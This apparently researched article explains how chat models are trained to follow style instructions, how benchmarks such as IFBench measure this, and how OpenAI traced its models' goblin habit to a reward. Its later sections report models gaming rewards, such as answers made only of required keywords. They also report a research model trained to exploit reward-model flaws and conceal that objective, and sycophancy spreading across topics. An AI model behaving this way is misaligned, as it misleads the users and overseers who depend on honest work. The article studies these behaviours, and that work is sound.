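# Unrequested jokes, missed word limits and other style failures in chat models

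## How chat models learn to follow instructions, and how they miss them

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a language model that a company has trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. People give these models instructions about style as well as content, including how long an answer should be, what tone it should take and which punctuation to leave out. The models often comply, but they sometimes fail in odd ways. A programmer may ask for help with code and get a metaphor about a goblin, a habit of OpenAI's models that the company describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A user may ban the em dash and find one in the next reply. Another may ask for 10,000 words and receive far fewer, a kind of failure that the benchmark LIFEBench measures. Explaining these failures takes some knowledge of how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant,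 because each stage of that work can affect the model's style.

### From text predictor to assistant

Every chat model starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It reads and writes one token at a time (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word), and it learns from a vast amount of internet text which token is likely to come next. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering, since lists of similar questions are common online. A base model also has no settled style. It continues in the manner of the text before it, and it can be good at recognising that manner. For example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named the journalist Timothy B. Lee as the author of 143 words from an article newer than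 the model.

Instruction tuning is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The practice comes from InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT from OpenAI's base model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, some created for this purpose and others submitted by OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their answers.

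The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. Training adjusts these scores so that, for two answers A and B, the difference *r*(A) − *r*(B) matches the log odds that a contractor would prefer A. A difference of zero means a 50% chance that the contractor would prefer A, and a difference of one means a chance of about 73%. Any trait that contractors tend to prefer can raise the score, whether it is accuracy or a friendlier opening, and the score doesn't show which trait was responsible.

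The last step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the model towards answers that scored well. A penalty kept the model close to the fine-tuned version, because a model trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The reward models did make mistakes, predicting only about 72% of the choices of the contractors they had learned from. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so which answer was better was partly a matter of taste. The procedure still worked well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

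Developers can now train models to follow some instructions without a reward model. A short program can count words or look for a banned character, and the result can serve as the reward. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added up to six such constraints to each training prompt and rewarded the model for each one its answer satisfied. An open model with 8 billion parameters improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on a test made of constraints that were not in its training.

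Any training stage after the base model could teach a style that nobody chose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and copies their writers' habits along with the substance. Training with a reward model adds the tastes of the people who ranked the answers. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected, but did not test, that the contractors had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

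Reinforcement learning is probably the stage most likely to turn a small preference into a conspicuous habit, because it repeatedly pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. The evidence for this stage is also better. OpenAI compared the scores of training answers that mentioned goblins with those that didn't, and traced the goblins to a reward meant to encourage a playful personality. The company also found goblins in the fine-tuning examples for a later model. Companies reuse model-written answers as examples, so a habit from one stage can return through another.

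### Whose instructions a model reads

Most products give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company or developer that the model reads before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages, which come from OpenAI, from developer messages, which come from whoever builds an application on the model. It ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and, last, guidelines. A higher-ranked instruction overrides a lower-ranked one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. Guidelines are defaults that even an implied instruction can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

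Saved preferences add more text to the prompt. ChatGPT users could once select a personality named "Nerdy", and this added a passage written by OpenAI to the system prompt, including an instruction to undercut pretension "through playful use of language".

Users typically see their own messages and the model's replies, and they may not know that developer or system messages exist. A developer's aims can also differ from theirs. For example, a shop that runs a chatbot might require a cheerful greeting that its customers don't want. Developers may not see every instruction either, because OpenAI may insert system messages of its own. These hidden prompts sometimes become public. When OpenAI published the code of Codex CLI, its coding agent, Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that OpenAI had twice instructed the model in the system prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons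 or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the software drops part of the history and tends to keep recent and relevant messages. The user may not know which parts are gone, and they might include a style rule from the first message. Someone who sees only a request and a disappointing answer therefore can't always tell whether the model broke an instruction, never received it, or followed a different one.

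### Four kinds of departure

*Unrequested content* is material that no instruction asked for and the task did not need, such as the goblin in the coding answer. No rule forbade it when the habit first appeared, so the model did not, strictly speaking, disobey an instruction. The goblin shows the model's default style, which is how it writes when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

*Breaking a checkable constraint* means violating an instruction in a way that a program can detect. Two clear examples are using an em dash when the user has banned it and writing 3,000 words when asked for 10,000.

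*Missing a soft constraint* means failing to follow an instruction that takes judgement to verify. For example, an answer that lapses into the voice of a textbook misses the instruction "Keep the persona of a tour guide", though two readers might disagree about where the lapse begins. A user can often express the same wish as a soft constraint, such as "be brief", or as a checkable one, such as "under 100 words". A user who types "be brief" may well have a number in mind.

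*Following an instruction too literally* means satisfying its wording but defeating its purpose. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from their own training. The prompt was a word problem about how much a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, and certain words such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model's answer consisted only of the required words, repeated in bold type, and gave no price.

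That model had learned from a reward based only on how many constraints an answer met, regardless of how well it addressed the question. To check how general the problem was, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate answers against the prompts with the constraints removed. It rated answers written after the training lower than those written before. The researchers then tried a mixed reward, in which an answer that met its constraints earned a bonus if a reward model also rated it well and lost half a point if not. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, the constraint-only training had cut the model's score from 33.5 to 21.3, and the mixed reward brought it back to 31.6. But the mixed reward also lowered the score on unfamiliar constraints from 44.6% to 30%, which erased about three quarters of the gain from constraint-only training.

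### How researchers measure instruction following

The standard early test for checkable constraints was IFEval, from 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), and short programs mark the answers. By 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues report, even models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. The researchers thought most models had overfitted to those 25 types without gaining the general skill, so they wrote 58 new ones and called the result IFBench. Its prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots, with constraints added. One prompt, which EvalScope's *IFBench* reproduces, requires the response to use "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models when IFBench came out, scored below 50% on it.

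Scores have risen a good deal since. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, listed Grok 4.20 from xAI at 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Three recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top on a broad index of ability. General capability evidently doesn't guarantee precise instruction following. Declan Jackson of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that precise instruction following overlaps little with the skills most labs actively train for, such as coding.

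Ai2 argued at the time that IFBench had not saturated and still distinguished between strong models. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from that index, saying it no longer distinguished between them well enough. The firm still runs the test separately, asking each model 294 questions five times each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. The record had risen by less than half a point since May, and the best model still failed about one attempt in six.

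Models score lower on a harder test, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which takes nearly all of the IFBench constraint types and places up to three of them at different points in a conversation. A model passes a task only if its final answer satisfies every constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models tested, with 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. The researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries, so none were impossible. The 14 models do not include the newest flagships of late 2026, which may do better.

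Soft constraints need a judge, which can be a person but is usually another language model working through a list of yes-or-no questions about the answer. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models against careful human annotation of 842 instructions. Each judge ranked several answers by how well they followed the instruction, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Human annotators reached 0.755, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609. The judges were much better at confirming that an answer met a constraint than at noticing that it broke one, and they were less reliable at verifying style constraints than objective ones.

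No dedicated reward model in that study scored above 0.2. This matters for training as well as testing, because a reward model usually supplies the reward when no program can check the answer. The comparison is a little unfair, since most reward models learn to score overall quality and the study measured only instruction following. Even so, the low scores suggest one reason why models might learn to follow a request for a light tone less well than a word limit, which is that the training signal for tone is weak.

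In Xu and colleagues' test, swapping one judge for another also shifted a model's score on soft constraints by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on soft constraints, whereas other Claude models scored low on IFBench. Its lead calls for some caution because the same model wrote the tasks, supplied the solutions used to decide which tasks to keep, and served as one of the three judges.

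A model can score high on any of these tests and still write bad answers or add things nobody asked for. The programs behind IFEval and IFBench check only the constraints in the prompt, so an answer with the right keywords passes regardless of its quality. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints are contrived, and that many constraints in real use have no easy check. The programs also miss most unrequested content. For example, a summary that meets its word limit passes even if it mentions a goblin for no reason. IFBench also has a looser way of scoring, which deletes the first or last line of an answer before checking it, so a chatty opening that would break a rule under strict scoring may not be counted.

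## Goblins in ChatGPT: a rewarded style that spread

The goblins are a clear and unusually well documented case of unrequested content, because OpenAI investigated its own models and published an explanation on 29 April 2026. The explanation is brief, comes from the company responsible, and reports percentages without the data behind them. Users and an outside testing site also recorded the habit, so there is little doubt that it was real, but its cause is harder to confirm from outside OpenAI.

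### The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company began checking ChatGPT's answers for particular style habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words could still have been rare, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

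The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 counted three goblins in four messages, including "legal goblins" and "the important goblin", and estimated that the word came up in more than half of all conversations. Mother Jones (2026) collected other examples, including a description of ovens as "filthy little goblins". In most of these phrases, "goblin" means a nuisance, such as a legal complication or a dirty oven.

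OpenAI then compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each of ChatGPT's personalities. GPT-5.2 was the natural baseline because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The table combines the figures from OpenAI's chart that PC Gamer reported with those in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026).

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 level as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
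|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | slight falls | just under 1 |

Mentions grew most in the personalities with the most playful or pointed tone and fell in the two with names that suggest a businesslike tone. The habit evidently depended a good deal on the intended tone.

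### How concentrated the goblins were

Nerdy was a niche choice. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how far apart the two groups were:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342
- ratio between them: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

Responses under Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If, for example, 10,000 responses contained 300 mentions of goblins, the 250 Nerdy responses would have 200 of them, an average of 0.8 each. The other 9,750 would share the remaining 100, or about one for every 98 responses. The ratio would be the same for any total number of mentions.

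The system prompt that came with the personality was part of the reason. In it, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and said that the world's strangeness "must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". The published parts of the prompt mention no creatures, so a Slashdot commenter's claim that OpenAI had almost specifically asked for the behaviour seems too strong. Playfulness is a soft constraint, which a model could meet with puns, anecdotes or other odd comparisons. The prompt also can't explain why mentions of creatures multiplied between two versions of the model, unless OpenAI rewrote it in the meantime. OpenAI said that the prompt only partly explained the quirkiness.

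OpenAI also argued that a general internet fashion for goblins would have appeared more evenly across ChatGPT. That is a reasonable argument against a general fashion, but people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about games and fantasy than other users do. The concentration figure doesn't show how much of the effect came from these users rather than from the prompt or the training. OpenAI therefore examined the training.

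### What the audit compared

OpenAI suspected the part of its reinforcement learning that taught models to follow personality instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model can write many answers to the same task, so OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same matters because a reward that was higher for fantasy stories could otherwise look like a reward for goblins.

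The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it examined, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with outputs mentioning the creatures scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent and these outputs were equally likely to score higher or lower in each, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 75 tries, and less often with more datasets. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though OpenAI picked this reward out of several, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely.

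A more serious limit of the comparison is that answers with goblins probably differ from answers without them in other ways. An answer that mentions goblins is likely to contain jokes elsewhere, and those jokes may have earned the higher score. The comparison therefore supports the claim that answers containing goblins scored better, but doesn't show that the word itself was the reason.

Whether the reward responded to the word "goblin" or to a broader kind of whimsy hardly matters for how the habit grew, because training strengthens whatever high-scoring answers contain, including features that didn't raise the score. The difference matters more for fixing the habit. Deleting the word from the data would remove what was being rewarded if the reward responded to the word itself, but if it responded to whimsy, the model could start overusing another whimsical word.

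In a stricter test, researchers would take an answer that calls a software bug a goblin, change only the word "goblin" to "problem", and score both versions. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a habitual construction in models' Mandarin writing, scored each answer against minimally edited counterparts in this way, using reward models and a language model as a judge. It also traced how often the construction appeared at successive training stages of models with public weights. OpenAI reported no edited pairs of this kind.

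### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside Nerdy, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked creature words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

Goblins could still be much more common with the prompt than without it, even if both rates grew by the same factor. For example, if they rose from 10 to 40 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it, both rates would have quadrupled, but the rate with the prompt would still be a hundred times higher.

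Training changes the model's parameters, and the model uses the same parameters whichever system prompt it reads. An adjustment that makes goblins more likely after the Nerdy prompt can therefore make them more likely after other prompts too, unless something in training teaches the model to treat the prompts differently. Other experiments have found that training for one trait shifts traits that nobody targeted, which *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) calls spillover.

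OpenAI's two sets of figures do not fully agree, however, and OpenAI did not reconcile them. During training, mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the prompt. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions in ChatGPT grew about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. The two sets cover different things, since the first follows a model through training, while the second compares two finished products with real users and several kinds of system prompt. Both show some growth outside Nerdy, but how much of the habit carried over is unclear.

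Something else in the same training run could instead have raised both rates. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward and counting goblin mentions would test this, but OpenAI reported no such experiment. Researchers who deliberately train a habit into a model can make that comparison because they control what goes into the training. OpenAI said only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

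Reinforcement learning was not the only route. OpenAI described a loop with five steps, by which a habit can pass from rewarded answers into training examples:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model starts to use the word more often in the answers it produces during training, which engineers call rollouts.
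4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that learns from the examples uses the word more readily still, and its answers can supply the next set of examples.

The habit can lose its connection to Nerdy at the fourth step. If developers later train a model on an answer written under the Nerdy prompt, using it as an example of good writing in general, nothing in that training links the goblin to a special personality. The same can happen when they use such answers to train a reward model.

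OpenAI looked for evidence of the loop in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data therefore contained the kind of examples that the fourth and fifth steps require, but the company didn't say how many there were, how many came from earlier models, or how many had a good reason to mention a goblin. The loop is plausible and has some support, but the link between the Nerdy reward and the creature words is better established.

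### The return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. Their use rose again with GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded.

According to OpenAI, the habit returned in GPT-5.5 because the model had started training before the company found the cause. The return shows that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 picked it up. The model's fine-tuning data contained mentions of goblins, and the faulty reward may also have been in place for some of its training.

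OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. When the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters, he got something that looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. According to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*, one user, a product manager named Barron Roth, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin", and he counted more than 20 unprompted mentions.

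The best outside evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare chat models. Arena plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words. It said the phenomenon was real and that its own set-up did not instruct models to avoid mentioning creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post that reproduced Arena's statement, also described a small experiment that found almost no sign of the habit. Its author put short questions to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Only GPT-5.2 often answered "goblin", doing so eight times out of ten when asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n".

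The author took this as evidence that training on human feedback had not caused the habit, reasoning that a habit learned that way should have shown up in such simple tests. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published an explanation that attributed the habit to a reward. The experiment was probably poorly designed to detect it. Three of its four questions allowed only a one-word answer, which leaves no room for a metaphor, and none set a casual tone. Ten tries are also too few to catch an uncommon habit. If a goblin appears in one answer out of a hundred, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. In a reply to the post, another user who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other turn of one conversation.

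### Why creatures, and since when

OpenAI's account does not explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures or how the reward worked. The scores may have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from a language model judging how well each answer fitted a description of the personality.

OpenAI's post doesn't mention human raters in connection with the goblins, but several commentators assumed that human feedback was the cause. Before OpenAI published its findings, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters had liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their preference. Mother Jones wrote that playful answers had done better with human evaluators, and Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that human feedback was the likely source. This could be right, since people often prefer playful answers.

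Riedl also offered an explanation that applies whether or not people rated the answers. OpenAI may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, he said, while the model optimised for it "in a very narrow way". A reward for playfulness has to rely on signs of it in the text, and a goblin in a paragraph about insurance is easy to detect. If such answers score well, the model can repeat the goblin instead of finding a joke that suits each subject. This explanation fits the evidence, though nobody outside the company has been able to test it on the actual reward.

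ChatGPT mentioned these creatures before GPT-5.1. For *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist searched old conversations and found "gremlin" in a chat with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on 23 November 2024, about a year before GPT-5.1. The first "goblin" was from 27 March 2025, and "gremlin" was frequent that March and April. The chats are all one person's, and the post gives dates but doesn't measure how often the words appeared. OpenAI acknowledged in its own post that the pattern might have begun before November 2025, and linked to a Reddit thread about this.

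The early sightings are evidence against the idea that the Nerdy reward created the habit from nothing, but they are compatible with OpenAI's loop. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes occasionally, and the second step of the loop assumes that some answers contain the word before training makes it more common. On this reading, the model already mildly associated a casual tone with creature words, and the reward made that association far stronger.

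The association could have come from ordinary human writing. The blogger Ace Linguist pointed to Tumblr, a social network whose users often call themselves goblins or gremlins, and noted reports of a 2024 deal for OpenAI to train on its data, but called this a guess without more information about which models used the words and when. A commenter in pants2's thread pointed instead to engineers, who have long blamed "gremlins in the machine" for faults they can't explain. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. Ace Linguist never saw Codex mention goblins, and suspected this was because the blogger always addressed it in an authoritative voice. This is consistent with OpenAI's chart, which shows no rise for the Professional and Efficient personalities.

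### The remedies, and whether they were superficial

OpenAI took four measures. One was to retire the Nerdy personality, which removed the prompt under which goblins were most common. Two thirds of all goblin mentions came from that personality, so retiring it was bound to reduce the total, but it did not change the model's parameters.

Removing the reward that favoured creatures addressed the cause that the audit had found. Filtering examples with creature words out of the training data addressed the loop, so that new models would not learn the habit from old examples. Neither measure can change a model that has already finished the training in question. The filter also depends on a list of known words, so it would miss a new overused word that no one had noticed, and a crude version could remove legitimate mentions of animals.

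For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026). According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026), the instruction appears twice in a system prompt of more than 3,500 words and is absent from the prompts for earlier models in the same file. The excerpt in Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* shows that one copy directly follows an instruction that the tone of the final answer must match the model's personality, so OpenAI was asking for a personality while forbidding one of the ways the model expressed it.

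The ban doesn't remove the model's underlying habit, as OpenAI showed by publishing a short command for users who wanted the creatures back. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. The model's parameters are the same either way. Such bans are also unreliable, as users who have tried to forbid em dashes know.

Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer called the ban a "band aid solution" and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. That is a fair description of GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it leaves out OpenAI's changes to the reward and the data, which address the cause more directly than an instruction does.

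Riedl's criticism of the development process is harder to answer. He argued that companies are under pressure to release models quickly and may not discover an unwanted behaviour until months after it has entered the training. "This time it's goblins and next time it's something else," he said. The chronology partly supports him. OpenAI measured the rise in November but found the connection to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4 came out in March, when it had already begun training the next model with goblins in its training data. Users and employees gave the first warnings, since the habit did not show up as a drop in test scores. OpenAI replied, in effect, that the investigation had given its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing problems at their source. It did not describe the tools in enough detail for others to judge whether they would catch the next habit sooner.

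Models trained after the repair offer a better test of the explanation than anything in the April post. If the reward and the recycled examples caused the habit, these models should rarely mention goblins even when no instruction forbids it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT from 6 August. Counting creature words in their answers in casual conversations, with no ban in the prompt, would show whether OpenAI had removed the habit or only suppressed it with an instruction.

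## Habits trained in on purpose

Some researchers have trained a habit into a model on purpose. Their experiments are a better test than the goblin case, which alone can't settle whether a habit rewarded in one setting spreads to others.

### A model trained to please reward models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

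Llama first learned to predict invented documents, which described 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate and for sports answers that ask about the user's favourite team. This was similar to how a base model learns from web pages, so nothing yet rewarded Llama for writing in any particular way.

In the next stage, the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of the preferences. For each prompt they collected six answers, four of them written under an instruction to get the highest possible score from a reward model. A language model judge counted how many applicable preferences each answer satisfied, and this count was the reward. The researchers then paired the two best answers with the two worst and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the better answer in a pair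 relative to the worse one.

They kept five other preferences out of this stage by discarding any example where one of them appeared or could have appeared. The 52nd preference seems to be a supposed dislike of answers that admit to flaws in the training. It matches the final stage, in which they taught the model to conceal its objective.

To test the result, the researchers took five of the 46 rewarded preferences and all five unrewarded ones, and had Claude write 100 prompts for each. The prompts gave the model an obvious opportunity to show the habit where it would be inappropriate, such as in response to a request for a French onion soup recipe. DPO made the rewarded habits more common and also substantially increased the five unrewarded ones. The trained model added a good deal of unrequested content to its conversations. It ended an explanation of photosynthesis with documentary recommendations,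 and it mentioned that July has "31.0 days" in an answer about its goals. In an AI auditor's log that Anthropic also published, a model that had learned about the same fictional research included reminders to vote in answers about sewing.

The results depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers instead of DPO, the rewarded habits still increased, but the unrewarded ones became rarer than after training on the documents alone. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples in which an unrewarded habit could have appeared but didn't. A model that imitates such examples learns to leave the habit out. This affects DPO less because both answers in a pair usually lack the habit, and the model learns only from the difference between them.

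The evidence is mixed on whether the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. One internal feature was active when the model displayed several different habits, and also when it read the documents, which suggests a shared mechanism. But the researchers also showed the model news articles that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. After training, the Llama model favoured the reward models' preferences over the others only slightly more than before, and the margins of error largely overlapped. In Marks and colleagues' original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points.

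### What the documents contributed

Every DPO-trained model in the replication had first learned from the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the unrewarded habits would have spread without the documents. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a smaller scale in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters with two behaviours each. One of them, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers trained two open models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours.

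The other behaviour then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared after training on the documents alone or on the questions and answers alone. The style mattered too. A model trained on documents about Ducky and then trained to explain science like a teacher never discouraged friendships. The link could also pass through an intermediate behaviour. When further documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, subsequent training on the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the duck style and whisky.

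These rates come from ten questions per behaviour, each asked ten times. The questions were meant to bring the behaviour out, so the rates don't show how often whisky would come up in a conversation about something else. The documents could also state the connection outright. Those for a character that loves owls and acacias were supposed to say that anyone whose favourite animal isn't the owl has no particular preference for a tree. Even so, the controls make it likely that the documents in the Anthropic experiment caused much of the spread of habits that nobody had rewarded.

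### Spread without an explanation

Habits can also spread beyond the topic they were trained on when no document describes them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then replied to unrelated chat prompts in Spanish and in capitals. The training contained no examples of normal writing on other subjects that could have taught the model to limit the style to maths.

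The researchers could block either habit by naming it in a system prompt during training. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for the test, the model almost never used Spanish but often still wrote in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction that already calls for a habit makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. If the same is true of reinforcement learning, it might help explain the goblins. The published parts of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt called for playfulness but not for creatures, so the creature words would have been the more surprising part of the rewarded answers and the more likely to spread.

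Flattery seems to spread across topics especially easily. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree with the user, when answering legal or medical questions. Across different amounts and types of training, the models were sycophantic about as often in other topics, such as finance and sport, as in the training topic. For example, a model that was sycophantic in 70% of its legal answers would be expected to be sycophantic in roughly 70% of its financial ones. Unsafe advice spread less readily, and training only the last few layers of the network could reduce its spread but had little effect on sycophancy. Ordinary adjustments, such as training for less time, mostly weakened a habit in all topics instead of confining it to the training topic.

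Some side effects have no obvious connection to the training topic. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to act as if it lived in the 19th century, an example of what they called weird generalisation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for similar cases. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on each set of about 150 questions and answers, and kept the set only if a chosen behaviour became more frequent than chance variation in the original model could explain.

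The search produced 6,575 such training sets for eight behaviours, one of them a 19th-century persona. One set consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. Of the sets that produced the 19th-century persona, 85% also did so in all five other models the researchers tried. In 63% of cases, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets correctly named a behaviour that the data would produce, when guessing would have given 50%. Reading the training data is therefore a poor way to foresee a habit. The researchers searched for these effects deliberately, so the results don't establish that they are common. Many of the effects were modest, and some failed to appear when the researchers trained the model again.

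*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* gives a more typical figure, based on 24 traits in three models. On average, the other traits shifted about a quarter as much as the one the researchers targeted. Some of this shift occurred whichever trait they targeted, so a new habit after fine-tuning isn't always due to the specific content of the examples.

### Planting the goblin itself

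In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the ChatGPT case. They had a language model answer varied requests and always include the word "goblin", then fine-tuned two small open models on the answers under a fixed system prompt. They did this with 15 system prompts and four behaviours, including sycophancy, which gave 120 trained models. They then had each model answer new requests under its own prompt and under the others.

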